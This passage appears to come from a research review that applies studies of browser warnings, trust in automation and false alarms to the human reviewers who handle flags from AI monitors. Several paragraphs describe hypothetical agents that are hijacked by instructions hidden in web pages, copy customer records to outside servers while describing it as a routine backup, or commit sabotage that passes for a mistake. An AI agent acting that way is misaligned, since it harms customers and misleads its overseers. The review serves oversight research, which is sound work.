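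Where the warnings put information seems to have mattered too. Chrome described the error in the main text of its warning, and click-through rates differed by 24 percentage points between error types. Firefox put the details in the second box, where rates for the main types differed by less than eight points. Akhawe and Felt infer that Chrome's users were responding to the description. The comparison isn't quite fair, because anyone who reached Firefox's second box had already clicked twice to get past the warning and had probably decided to proceed. But few users looked for more information. They clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button for 1.6% of its certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox data opened "Technical Details".

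Technical skill did not make people more likely to heed warnings. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, overrode 34.8% of phishing warnings, while those on Windows overrode 8.9%. People who ran the nightly test version of Chrome overrode 54.8% of its malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the ordinary version. There were exceptions. For example, Linux users overrode Chrome's malware warning less often than Windows users did. Akhawe and Felt assumed that these groups were more skilled and had no direct measure of skill. They suggest that experts may feel confident in their computers' security, be curious about blocked sites or find warnings patronising. A review team of experienced engineers may therefore not take flags more seriously than other people would.

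### Redesigning Chrome's warning

Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings at a rate 37 percentage points higher than Firefox users did, so Google had reason to try a new design. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) showed randomly chosen Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning. (SSL is the older name for the technology behind secure connections.) The click-through rate was 56.1%, compared with 67.9% for Chrome's own warning. The copy left out Firefox's second box, which would probably have lowered the rate by another eight points. The researchers therefore estimated that design explained between a third and a half of the gap.

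The rest may have had little to do with how people reacted to warnings. Suppose someone leaves one faulty site after seeing the warning but visits another nine times. Firefox remembers the decision about the second site, so the user sees two warnings and overrides one, a rate of 50%. Chrome warns on every visit, so the same user overrides nine of ten warnings. Chrome also did not let users override warnings on some sensitive sites, such as PayPal, where people might have been most cautious. Akhawe and Felt calculated that this could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

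Most of the smaller changes Google tried had little effect on the click-through rate. The rate was about one percentage point higher when Chrome's warning included a drawing of a policeman or a red traffic light, and 1.4 points lower with a drawing of a criminal. Google's copy of the Firefox warning required two clicks, but 98% of people who made the first click also made the second.

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, then rewrote the warning completely. They removed the technical terms and lowered the reading level from eleventh grade to roughly seventh. They also made the recommended choice look like the obvious one, an approach they call opinionated design. Chrome's prominent, bright blue button for going back and its half-hidden link for going on both date from this redesign. They ran four versions at once in pre-release copies of Chrome to separate the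 effect of the wording from that of the layout.

| Text | Layout | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, on a grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, on a yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording alone raised adherence by about one percentage point, while the new layout raised it by 26. After Google released the grey version, adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, after tens of millions more warnings, so novelty alone does not explain the improvement.

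The researchers had cared more about comprehension than adherence, but they failed to achieve it. They showed survey respondents the text of a warning and asked which of two things might happen to someone who ignored it while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly said that a hacker might read the email, and the rest said that the computer might get malware. This was better than the 37.7% for Chrome's old text but no better than guessing. When respondents were asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored a warning on Bank of America's site, only 18% chose bank statements, and 65% thought that everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

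Respondents rated an attack as more likely when the warning appeared during online banking than when it appeared while someone was watching films. They were right, since banks rarely misconfigure their sites, but they made this distinction with every browser's warning text, old or new.

The redesign therefore shows that people's behaviour can change a great deal without their understanding the danger much better. This makes the result hard to apply to reviewers, who have to distinguish true flags from false ones. Felt and her co-authors wanted everyone to turn back, because they could not tell which warnings were about real attacks and turning back only slightly inconveniences a browser user. If a company made "stop the agent" a large blue button and hid "dismiss", its reviewers would probably stop more agents, including harmless ones, without judging flags any better.

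### Asking users at the time

Telemetry records what people do but not why. For *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings* (2018), Reeder, Felt and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users when they saw a real warning, and asked why they had obeyed or ignored it. People gave many reasons, which varied with the situation. The researchers found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, in modern warnings. They concluded that browser makers would have to fix a range of smaller misunderstandings.

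The survey is good evidence that habituation is not the main reason people give for clicking. Asking them straight away also avoids many of the memory problems that affect later interviews. But people can't easily report that they failed to notice something, and a survey prompts them to give a reason even if they clicked without one. The survey is therefore compatible with the brain-imaging results if habituation is common but only occasionally determines what people do.

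### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

A higher adherence rate is an improvement only if the warnings are worth obeying. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that most security advice isn't. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, compared the effort that advice demands from everyone with the harm it prevents for the few who would otherwise become victims. If an attack harms a person to the extent *H*, and the advice reduces their yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δ*p*, the advice is worth following only if

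yearly cost of following it < Δ*p* × *H*

If an attack catches 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim to phishing each year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average loss across all users was 2.22 minutes a year. Someone who spent a minute a day checking web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much. Herley valued time at twice the minimum wage, so an hour from each of the 180 million American adults online was worth $2.6 billion in total, and a minute a day from each would cost $15.9 billion a year.

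Certificate warnings did even worse in this calculation. Phishing sites at the time almost never used certificates, so they didn't set off the warnings, and Herley found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Nearly all the warnings were false alarms. Users were right to ignore them, and security experts who called those users lazy had overlooked the value of users' time.

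Herley overstated the case, or at least it became outdated. Felt, Ainslie and their co-authors cite later attacks in which certificate warnings did appear, including an attack on Facebook users in Syria that the country's telecoms ministry allegedly carried out. An average loss measured in minutes is also a poor measure of the harm to a dissident whom such an attack could send to prison. The calculation shows that ignoring warnings can be reasonable, but not that people ignore them for that reason, since someone who has stopped noticing warnings saves as much time as someone who ignores them after thinking about it.

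With AI monitors, the argument applies mainly to the employer, because a company pays reviewers to examine flags, whereas browser users give up their own time to obey warnings. If nearly every flag is false, the company may be wasting its money, but a reviewer has less reason to object than a browser user does. The harm may also be much larger and fall on other people, as when an agent leaks customer records, so even a small chance of preventing it may justify a lot of checking.

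### Chrome's current policy

Google has since worked hard to show fewer unnecessary warnings. Weinberger and Felt tested six rules for how long Chrome should remember that a user had overridden a certificate warning. Adherence ranged from 56% to 70% depending on the rule. Some of this difference may come from how adherence is counted, because while Chrome remembers an override, it shows no new warning for the user to override again. But a user who sees fewer pointless warnings also has less reason to distrust the next one. Remembering a decision for longer also means that a user who wrongly overrode a real warning stays exposed for longer. Chrome settled on a fixed period, which ends early if the site presents a valid certificate.

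A company would face the same choice if its reviewers could tell a monitor to stop flagging a certain kind of action. The reviewers would see fewer repeated flags, but one bad decision could hide many later cases.

Google has been similarly careful with its newest warning, which concerns sites that don't encrypt their connections. Chrome used to give a passive warning, loading the site and putting "Not secure" in the address bar. By default, it now gives every user an active warning that asks for permission before loading the site, as *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced in October.

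If Chrome had warned about every unencrypted page, users would have seen a warning on about 1 in 50 page visits, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Google instead leaves out private addresses, such as those of home routers and office networks, and doesn't repeat the warning for sites a person visits regularly. In a trial with a small share of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three. Google now says most people are unlikely to see the warnings, according to *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026).

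Certificate warnings could become more common for a while in 2027. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), the browser will stop trusting certificates that depend on an issuer with an ECDSA P-256 cryptographic key on 15 March, as part of a move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Google has contacted the issuers, but any site that misses the deadline will trigger a full-page warning, and most of those sites will presumably be honest. If many sites miss it and users then override other certificate warnings more often, that would suggest that false alarms had damaged the warning's credibility, since its design would not have changed.

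### Predictions for flags

If this view is right, the rate at which reviewers ignore flags should vary widely between monitors, as it did between browser warnings. A reviewer might dismiss most of one monitor's flags unread and examine nearly all of another's in the same shift. That rate should also fall when flags become more accurate and when they make the reason for suspicion clear. The Chrome and Firefox data suggest that the reason should be in the flag's main text, because few reviewers may open a link to find it.

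When an improvement appears would help to show whether it comes from clearer design or from less habituation. In the app-store experiment, varying the warnings' appearance helped only gradually, whereas Chrome's redesign worked immediately and kept working. If reviewers handle a clearer flag better from the first day, clarity is probably the reason. A benefit that appears only after weeks would suggest that the new flag reduces habituation.

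The cry-wolf explanation also predicts that greater accuracy will help. To test design separately, a company would therefore have to improve how its flags present the evidence without changing how many of them are true.

The browser studies also provide little evidence on whether good design still works when people see many warnings. Most Chrome users in Felt and Ainslie's data saw no more than one certificate warning a month, so they had little chance to become habituated. A reviewer who gets dozens of flags a day sees far more than even the app-store students did, and might tire of even very good flags.

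## The view that a first impression decides whether a warning is believed

When a browser warns about a website, the user already has some opinion of both the site and the browser's warnings. Users who trust the site may assume that the warning is a mistake, and those who have come to distrust the warnings may assume this about any site. Similarly, a reviewer could dismiss a true flag because of early trust in the agent or early distrust of the monitor.

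The two have much the same effect. Suppose that a monitor catches 90% of bad actions. The formula for precision then gives the chance that a flag is true, depending on what the reviewer believes:

| | Reviewer thinks the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions | Reviewer thinks it wrongly flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer thinks 1 in 1,000 of the agent's actions is bad | 47% | 8.3% |
| Reviewer thinks 1 in 10,000 is bad | 8.3% | 0.9% |

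A reviewer who thinks the agent is ten times safer will estimate the same chance that a flag is real as one who thinks the monitor is ten times more prone to false alarms. Nobody could tell from the flags a reviewer dismissed whether that reviewer trusted the agent or distrusted the monitor.

Either belief is reasonable if good evidence supports it. The stronger claim that first impressions are decisive means that people form these beliefs early, often on poor evidence, and then interpret later evidence to fit them.

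### Websites that people trust

In *Do security toolbars actually prevent phishing attacks?*, Wu, Miller and Garfinkel (2006) tested browser toolbars that displayed security information about the site a person was visiting. Many participants didn't look at the toolbar, even though the researchers had asked them to pay attention to it. Others noticed an alert but explained it away because the page looked right. A page's appearance is very weak evidence that it is safe, since people who build phishing pages copy the real ones.

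Toolbars are easy to overlook, so the participants who never looked at theirs may have missed it only because the design was poor. Habituation could also explain this. It accounts much less well for the participants who explained an alert away, because they must have paid attention to it first.

Personal experience of a site matters as well as its looks. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) analysed 3,875,758 malware warnings that Chrome users saw over four weeks. Users overrode 25.4% of the warnings about sites already in their browsing history, compared with 13.1% of those about new sites.

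The real effect of familiarity could be larger or smaller than this. When people clear their history or use several devices, some familiar sites look new, which would hide part of the difference. But a site presumably enters the history once someone clicks through a warning to reach it, so a user who overrides warnings about the same site every day would mostly count as visiting a familiar one. People may also have more reason to visit sites they know.

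Familiarity doesn't explain everything, because responses to warnings about familiar sites varied widely from day to day. Users overrode between 15.6% and 54.3% of these warnings, compared with 9.3% to 17.2% of warnings about new sites. Almuhimedi and colleagues had also expected the overall click-through rate to be higher on days when more of the blocked sites were familiar, but it wasn't.

The researchers suspected that news reports might be partly responsible, because of two incidents in February 2013 in which problems at an advertising network caused Chrome to show malware warnings on popular sites. On 4 February, the advertising company called the warning a false alarm and news outlets repeated this. Users clicked through 15% of warnings that day. On 9 February, news stories and social media posts urged people to obey the warnings, and the click-through rate fell from 15% to 8%, then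 returned to 15% once the warnings had disappeared from the popular sites. These two incidents are weak evidence that people will set aside their trust in a familiar site if someone gives them a reason to.

A survey gave clearer evidence about reputation. The researchers asked 1,397 online workers to imagine following a link a friend had posted on Facebook and getting Chrome's malware warning. In the basic version, 37% said they would continue to YouTube, but only 3% would continue to an obscure personal blog. The gap was large in all five versions. Across all of them, 34% thought malware was the most likely result of ignoring the warning about YouTube, compared with 77% for the blog. One participant wrote of YouTube, "I'd assume that the malware block is in error."

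Survey answers don't predict how often people would really click, but this bias should affect both sites equally. It's sensible to think YouTube is safer than an unknown blog, but participants mistakenly treated its reputation as evidence that the warning was false. Google's list of dangerous sites is very rarely wrong, and attackers do sometimes break into reputable sites. Chrome's warning already explained that a site could be dangerous even if the user had visited it safely before, so participants either didn't read that sentence or weren't convinced by it.

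In one version of the survey, participants could ask for more information before deciding. For YouTube, 16% did so, compared with 3% for the blog, so trust in a site made people curious about the warning as well as dismissive of it. But those who read more were just as likely to continue to the site as those who didn't. They complained that Google's security guide was too long and general, and they also found the more technical page frustrating.

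Some participants also distrusted the warning because they confused it with Chrome's certificate warnings, which they remembered as false alarms. Their poor impression of one kind of warning made them doubt a much better one.

### Systems that make mistakes early

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested whether early mistakes damage trust more than late ones by showing participants the same mistakes in different orders. Participants saw 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a name that an AI system had supposedly given the animal and a highlighted area that supposedly explained the choice. Nineteen of the names were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right names first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. Both groups rated their trust in the system after every five photographs.

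The order affected only participants who had studied entomology for at least a year. Those who saw the wrong names first trusted the system less on average, and their trust stayed low even though every name after the 21st was right. When the right names came first, they started with high trust and lowered it once the mistakes began. Novices trusted the system too much in either order, probably because they couldn't tell when it was wrong.

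The difference in average trust is weaker evidence of a lasting first impression than it seems. An unbiased person keeping a running tally of the system's accuracy would have averaged 80% over the eight ratings if the right names came first and 17% if the wrong ones did, but the tally would have reached 47.5% by the last photograph in either order. What people believed at the end is therefore a better test. Experienced participants who saw the right names first gave higher final estimates of the system's accuracy than those who saw the wrong ones first. On a trust questionnaire that everyone answered at the end, the effect of order fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

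Participants' comments also suggest that some had made up their minds. Of the 27 experienced participants who saw the wrong names first, 11 said they had never trusted the system, and only eight said their trust had risen. One noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because its early mistakes had been "too scandalous".

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) found much less. It showed 359 people 40 heavily blurred photographs of faces, each with a box where an AI model had supposedly located the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The model was right 60% of the time overall. For one group, its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed the same.

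All three groups placed the boxes about equally well and gave the model almost identical trust ratings. Order had a clear effect only on difficult photographs where the model had misplaced its box. On those, participants' boxes overlapped the model's by an average of 19% in the group that saw more mistakes early, and 24% in the other two. Seeing more of the model's mistakes early therefore helped slightly, by making people less willing to follow the model when it was wrong.

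In a second experiment, 354 people completed a session with a model that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. The researchers then told them that the model had learned from users' corrections, and gave everyone the same second session. People's agreement with the model in the second session did not depend on its accuracy in the first. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear of an update. That is plausible, but everyone who went on to the second session was told of an update, so the first impression may have faded even without that message.

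Neither experiment lasted longer than a single sitting. *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people through three sessions, two days apart. In each session, participants twice had to find the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements. They could ask an AI system for a suggestion, which was right throughout some sessions and wrong throughout others. Eight groups covered every possible sequence of right and wrong sessions.

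Among people who had only one accurate session, those who had it first reported more trust on average than those who had it last. The same caution about averages applies, since someone keeping a tally would show this difference too. In the groups with two accurate sessions, order made no significant difference to average trust. People whose inaccurate session came first trusted the system more after each of the two accurate sessions that followed. With only about 25 people in each group, though, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect of order.

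Whether people followed the suggestions depended much less on how the system had started. After two sessions of wrong advice, 67% of those who looked at the first suggestion in the third session submitted it, and 73% of those who looked at the second submitted that one. Both suggestions were correct, and participants could check each house against the requirements. When the first two sessions gave correct advice and the third gave wrong advice, only 11% submitted the wrong suggestions.

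Early errors seem to reduce trust more than late ones, but mainly among people who can recognise an error, and only slightly when they can check each answer themselves. Nourani and colleagues found that the effect lasted through a study of about 20 minutes. Tolmeijer and colleagues found signs of it over four days, but two good sessions could restore trust. None of these experiments shows whether a bad first week would still matter a month later.

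### An agent with a good record

For a reviewer, the equivalent of a familiar website would be an agent that has worked well for months or explains itself fluently. Suppose a monitor flags such an agent for copying customer records to an outside server, and the agent's notes describe this as a routine backup. The reviewer may believe the notes because the agent's earlier explanations were true. But the agent's record is a poor guide if someone has just hijacked the agent with instructions hidden in a web page, much as YouTube's would be if attackers had broken into the site.

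Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, separated the effect of a good record from that of a fluent argument. In one experiment, 420 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then got advice from GPT-4.5 on five of them. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. The fifth was the question each student had most confidently answered correctly, and the model always argued that the student was wrong. Some students discussed the questions with the model, while others got only a one-line hint giving its answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer to the last question.

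| Form of advice | Did students learn the right answer after each question? | Model had been right | Model had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

The model's record mattered a lot when students learned the right answers, but had no significant effect when they didn't. Conversation was more persuasive than a hint in every case. Even students who had seen the model get four questions wrong gave up a correct answer about a fifth of the time after talking to it.

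Trust also started high. In an earlier experiment with 123 students, who learned the right answers as they went, a model that was always wrong persuaded 56% of those it disagreed with on the first question and 35% on the fourth. The students mostly trusted the model until they had evidence against it, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved itself.

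A reviewer who closes a flag may never learn whether it was true, so their situation is closer to that of the students who got no answers. The agent's record might then influence the reviewer less than its argument does. The record could also be misleading, because wrongly closing a true flag leaves the agent looking reliable.

Other researchers have found that people judge AI systems by similar surface features. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI systems, and found that the features that made people trust an explanation were different from those that predicted a correct answer. But AI advice misled the teams in only 1.7% of the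 cases where they had started with the right answer, and they were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

Reviewers will probably resist an agent's explanation better than the students did. A flag alerts them to a possible problem, whereas the students had only a general caution that their adviser might not always be correct. Reviewers may also know more about the subject. In two of the experiments, students answered the first question confidently. The model then persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, so knowledge gave them some protection. But none of these experiments combined an AI system's argument with a monitor's flag, so the size of the effect on reviewers is unknown.

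Reviewers might also believe that an agent did something wrong but misjudge why. Students who had dealt with the always-wrong model thought it about equally likely that the model had made mistakes (5.7 on a seven-point scale) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). A reviewer who took sabotage for an honest mistake might fix the damage and let the agent continue working.

### A monitor's first week

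The first flags from a new monitor could shape a reviewer's opinion of it, just as early mistakes shaped the entomologists' opinion of the classifier. This would be unfortunate, because a monitor is likely to produce the most false flags when it is new, before its developers have adjusted it to the company's ordinary work. Experienced reviewers might be the most affected, because they can recognise a false flag.

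Each false flag also gives the reviewer a reason to trust the agent more, because the agent turns out to have done nothing wrong. The reviewer never sees the bad actions that the monitor misses, which would correct this impression. After a week of false flags, a reviewer may therefore think worse of the monitor and better of the agent. The table at the start of this section shows how quickly those two changes add up.

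The experiments give some hope that a better monitor would regain reviewers' trust. Telling reviewers about an update might also help, if people do reset their expectations. But participants in these experiments could easily see the improvement, because the system went from mostly wrong to mostly right. Most of a monitor's flags could still be false even after a tenfold cut in its false-positive rate, so a reviewer might handle dozens of flags before noticing any change.

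A company could test whether the first week matters by giving two groups of reviewers the same flags over a month, with most of the false ones in the first week for one group and in the last week for the other. It would then give both groups the same new flags, including some it knew to be true. If only the overall share of false alarms mattered, the groups would do equally well. If recent experience mattered most, the group with the late false flags would do worse. If first impressions lasted, the group with the early false flags would do worse.

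### Correcting a first impression

A browser user who doubts a malware warning usually can't inspect the site's code and has little evidence except the site's reputation. A reviewer has much more, and can open the transcript, see which files the agent copied and check where it sent them. The people in the housing study could also check a suggestion against the requirements, and most rejected bad suggestions from a system that had worked well for them for two sessions.

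People with access to evidence can still miss a defect if they don't look for the right thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw AI agents' work. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others. But nothing pointed them towards the defect, whereas a good flag identifies the action to examine.

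A transcript also contains the agent's own account of its work, which may be the source of the false impression. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies on how people check the work of an agent that operates a computer. Showing people the agent's steps provided useful context but could also give them a justification for relying too much on the agent. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on how often they were right.

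## The view that false alarms and rare events predict reviewers better

Pilots, air traffic controllers and baggage screeners resemble assigned reviewers more than browser users do, because answering alarms or looking for rare dangers is part of their job. Human-factors researchers have measured how these operators behave when many alarms are false and when real dangers are rare. If reviewers behave similarly, their response to a flag will depend mainly on the monitor's precision (the share of its flags that are true) and much less on how often they have seen the same warning.

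False alarms and rarity would affect different stages of review. A reviewer who expects a false alarm may close a flag without opening it, or leave it until later, while one who rarely finds anything may open every flag and still miss the true one.

### Compliance and reliance

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing while it is silent. For example, a pilot complies with a warning light for carburettor ice by acting when it comes on, and relies on it by not checking for ice while it is off. The distinction grew out of an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which people made poor use of a warning system whether or not its information was valid.

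A sensible operator would base compliance on precision, and reliance on the chance that all is well when the alarm is silent. These two can differ greatly. In the example of a million agent actions, the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate leaves 989,911 actions unflagged, and 10 of those are bad. Unflagged actions are harmless 99.999% of the time, but flagged actions are also harmless 99.1% of the time. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have low precision.

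False alarms mainly reduce compliance, because operators learn that they acted for nothing, while misses mainly reduce reliance, because operators learn that something can be wrong even when there is no alarm. These effects overlap somewhat. In 2009, Rice had people search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that produced either false alarms or misses. False alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance a little, while misses reduced reliance a lot and compliance a little. In other experiments, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance, perhaps because people notice false alarms more easily than misses.

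With AI monitors this imbalance is likely to be extreme. Reviewers find out about false alarms all day, but nobody finds out about a miss unless someone checks unflagged actions or the damage comes to light. The company, rather than the reviewer, usually decides how far to rely on the absence of a flag, because it chooses how many unflagged actions people check. A company could therefore keep relying on a monitor after its reviewers have stopped believing the flags.

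### Answering alarms in proportion

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) set out to confirm and measure the cry-wolf effect. They gave 138 students a demanding task that required thought and coordination, and interrupted it with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms also varied in urgency, from a green light with a mild cockpit sound to a red light with an urgent one.

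About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. For example, a person following this pattern would answer about one alarm in four if a quarter of the alarms were true. The other 10% or so of the students answered all the alarms or none.

Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is usually a poor strategy. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true, that nobody can tell which, and that answering a true alarm is worth as much as ignoring a false one. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe matching as a general human tendency to spread choices across options even when this reduces the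 total reward.

The students had another task to do, and each alarm they answered took them away from it. In that respect they were more like browser users than assigned reviewers. A reviewer with nothing else to do has less reason to skip a flag, although a long queue may also encourage skipping, since opening one flag means leaving another.

### When a flag is worth examining

Whether skipping a flag is a mistake depends on the cost of examining it. Let *p* be the monitor's precision, *H* the harm that a correct decision would avoid, *c* the chance that the reviewer recognises a true flag, and *k* the cost of the review. Examining the flag is worthwhile if

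*p* × *H* × *c* > *k*

Suppose a review costs $30, a bad action does $10,000 of harm that the reviewer could still prevent, and reviewers recognise 80% of true flags. A flag is worth examining if the monitor's precision is above 30 / (10,000 × 0.8), or about 0.4%. The monitor with 0.9% precision is above this threshold, even though nearly all its flags are false. Examining all 10,089 flags would cost about $303,000 and prevent $720,000 of harm.

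The earlier assumption of five minutes per flag is optimistic if the reviewer has to read a transcript properly. At 20 minutes each, reviewing all the flags would take about 3,360 hours, or nearly two years of one person's working time. A reviewer who opened flags at a rate equal to the monitor's precision would open about 90, which would take 30 hours. They would find about one true flag and leave roughly 89 other true flags unopened.

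| | Opens every flag | Matches response to precision |
|---|---|---|
| Flags opened | 10,089 | about 90 |
| Time needed | about 3,360 hours | 30 hours |
| True flags opened | 90 | about 1 |
| Cost of review | about $303,000 | about $2,700 |
| Harm prevented, on average | $720,000 | about $6,400 |

If all the flags look alike, each is equally worth opening, so the best policy is to open all of them or none. For example, if the harm were $3,000 instead of $10,000, the threshold would be 1.25% and no flag would be worth opening. The few students who answered every alarm or none used the right kind of strategy, though they may have chosen the wrong one of the two.

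Real flags rarely look alike. A reviewer might see at a glance that an agent has only deleted its own temporary files, and spend the time on a more worrying flag instead. Flags also vary in severity. If a bad action could do $1 million of harm, a flag would be worth opening even if only 1 in 20,000 such flags were true. A reviewer who opens 90 well-chosen flags could therefore do far better than the table suggests.

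A low rate of opening flags doesn't prove the cry-wolf effect either. A reviewer with 30 hours can open only 90 flags, however seriously they take the rest. To separate disbelief from lack of time, a company would have to check whether reviewers left flags unopened when they had time to spare.

### Aids that are worse than none

People can do worse with an aid than without one if the aid is unreliable enough. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 comparisons from 16 studies and estimated that an aid is more likely to hurt than help if its reliability is below 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

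Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated Wickens and Dixon's analysis with a better method in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Wickens and Dixon had mostly recorded whether each difference was statistically significant. Rein and colleagues measured how large each difference was, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and estimated the crossover at 65%. Their confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the true crossover could be much lower than 70%.

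Either figure is easy to misapply to AI monitors, because "reliability" here means the share of all cases the aid judges correctly, including those it correctly leaves unflagged. The monitor with 0.9% precision judges 99% of actions correctly. A monitor that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.99% of actions, because only 1 in 10,000 is bad.

Rein and colleagues met the same problem with Conflict Probe, a tool that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come too close. It easily passed their threshold when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, but fell below even the lower end of the confidence interval when they counted none of these pairs.

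An aid's precision had no statistically reliable connection with how much the aid helped, though precision should matter more if false alarms drive people's response. In one study, students searched artificial displays better with an aid than without it, even though only 23% of its alerts were true. The studies were few and their tasks very different, so a real connection could easily have gone undetected, but they give little support to any fixed minimum for precision.

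Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people worse on average. The same research group ran both, with similar flying tasks, and in both the aid was for something other than the participants' main task. In all seven studies where participants had a single task, the aid helped on average. Because the evidence that poor aids do harm comes from people who were busy with something else, it is a good reason to worry about a programmer who gets an alert while working, but a weaker reason to worry about a full-time reviewer.

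Participants in these studies could also see all the raw information themselves, but nobody can read a million agent actions, so the realistic alternative to a bad monitor is a random sample. A reviewer who opened 90 actions at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding a bad one, while 90 of the monitor's flags would include about 0.8 true ones on average. Even at 0.9% precision, a flagged action is about 89 times as likely to be bad as one picked at random.

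People sometimes keep relying on a poor aid, although the cry-wolf effect would suggest that they give up on it. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, say that people rely less on an aid as it gets worse, but may still rely on it below about 75% reliability, when they would do better to ignore it. Reviewers could therefore trust a poor monitor too much as well as too little.

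### False alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic control is a useful setting for testing the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory, because controllers are trained, lives can depend on their decisions, and their conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close, are often false. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar and alert records for 495 of these alerts. Overall, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%. The conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports that the alerts came from five facilities and gives slightly different totals.

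Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. The controllers seem to have been ignoring alerts that needed no response, rather than showing a cry-wolf effect. They also often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared, so they had evidently been watching the traffic themselves.

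People who review AI monitors' flags usually can't anticipate a flag, because they first learn of the case from it. They can check the transcript, but that takes longer than looking at a radar screen. Air traffic controllers also complied less with alerts about conflicts that were harder to visualise, and relied more on the absence of alerts. An agent's plan spread over hundreds of commands may be hard to visualise too, so reviewers might be least likely to heed flags when they most need help.

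Other studies of controllers have to be read with care. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, but many of those alerts were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of minimum-altitude warnings were a nuisance in facilities handling aircraft en route. They based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so it would be circular to cite the estimates as proof that controllers ignored alerts because they were a nuisance.

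The conflict alerts that Wickens and colleagues studied were also far more accurate than the monitor in the example, since more than half of them were true. Controllers may tolerate one false alert for each true one but not 111. Precision that low does occur in working safety systems. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports on a system in West African airspace that produced 315 alerts over 11 months, or about one a day. Experts judged 313 of them to be false, which is a precision of 0.6%.

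### Why people miss rare targets

A reviewer who opens every flag despite the false alarms still has to recognise the true ones. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like the X-ray images that baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people gave up each search sooner after many correct answers of "nothing there".

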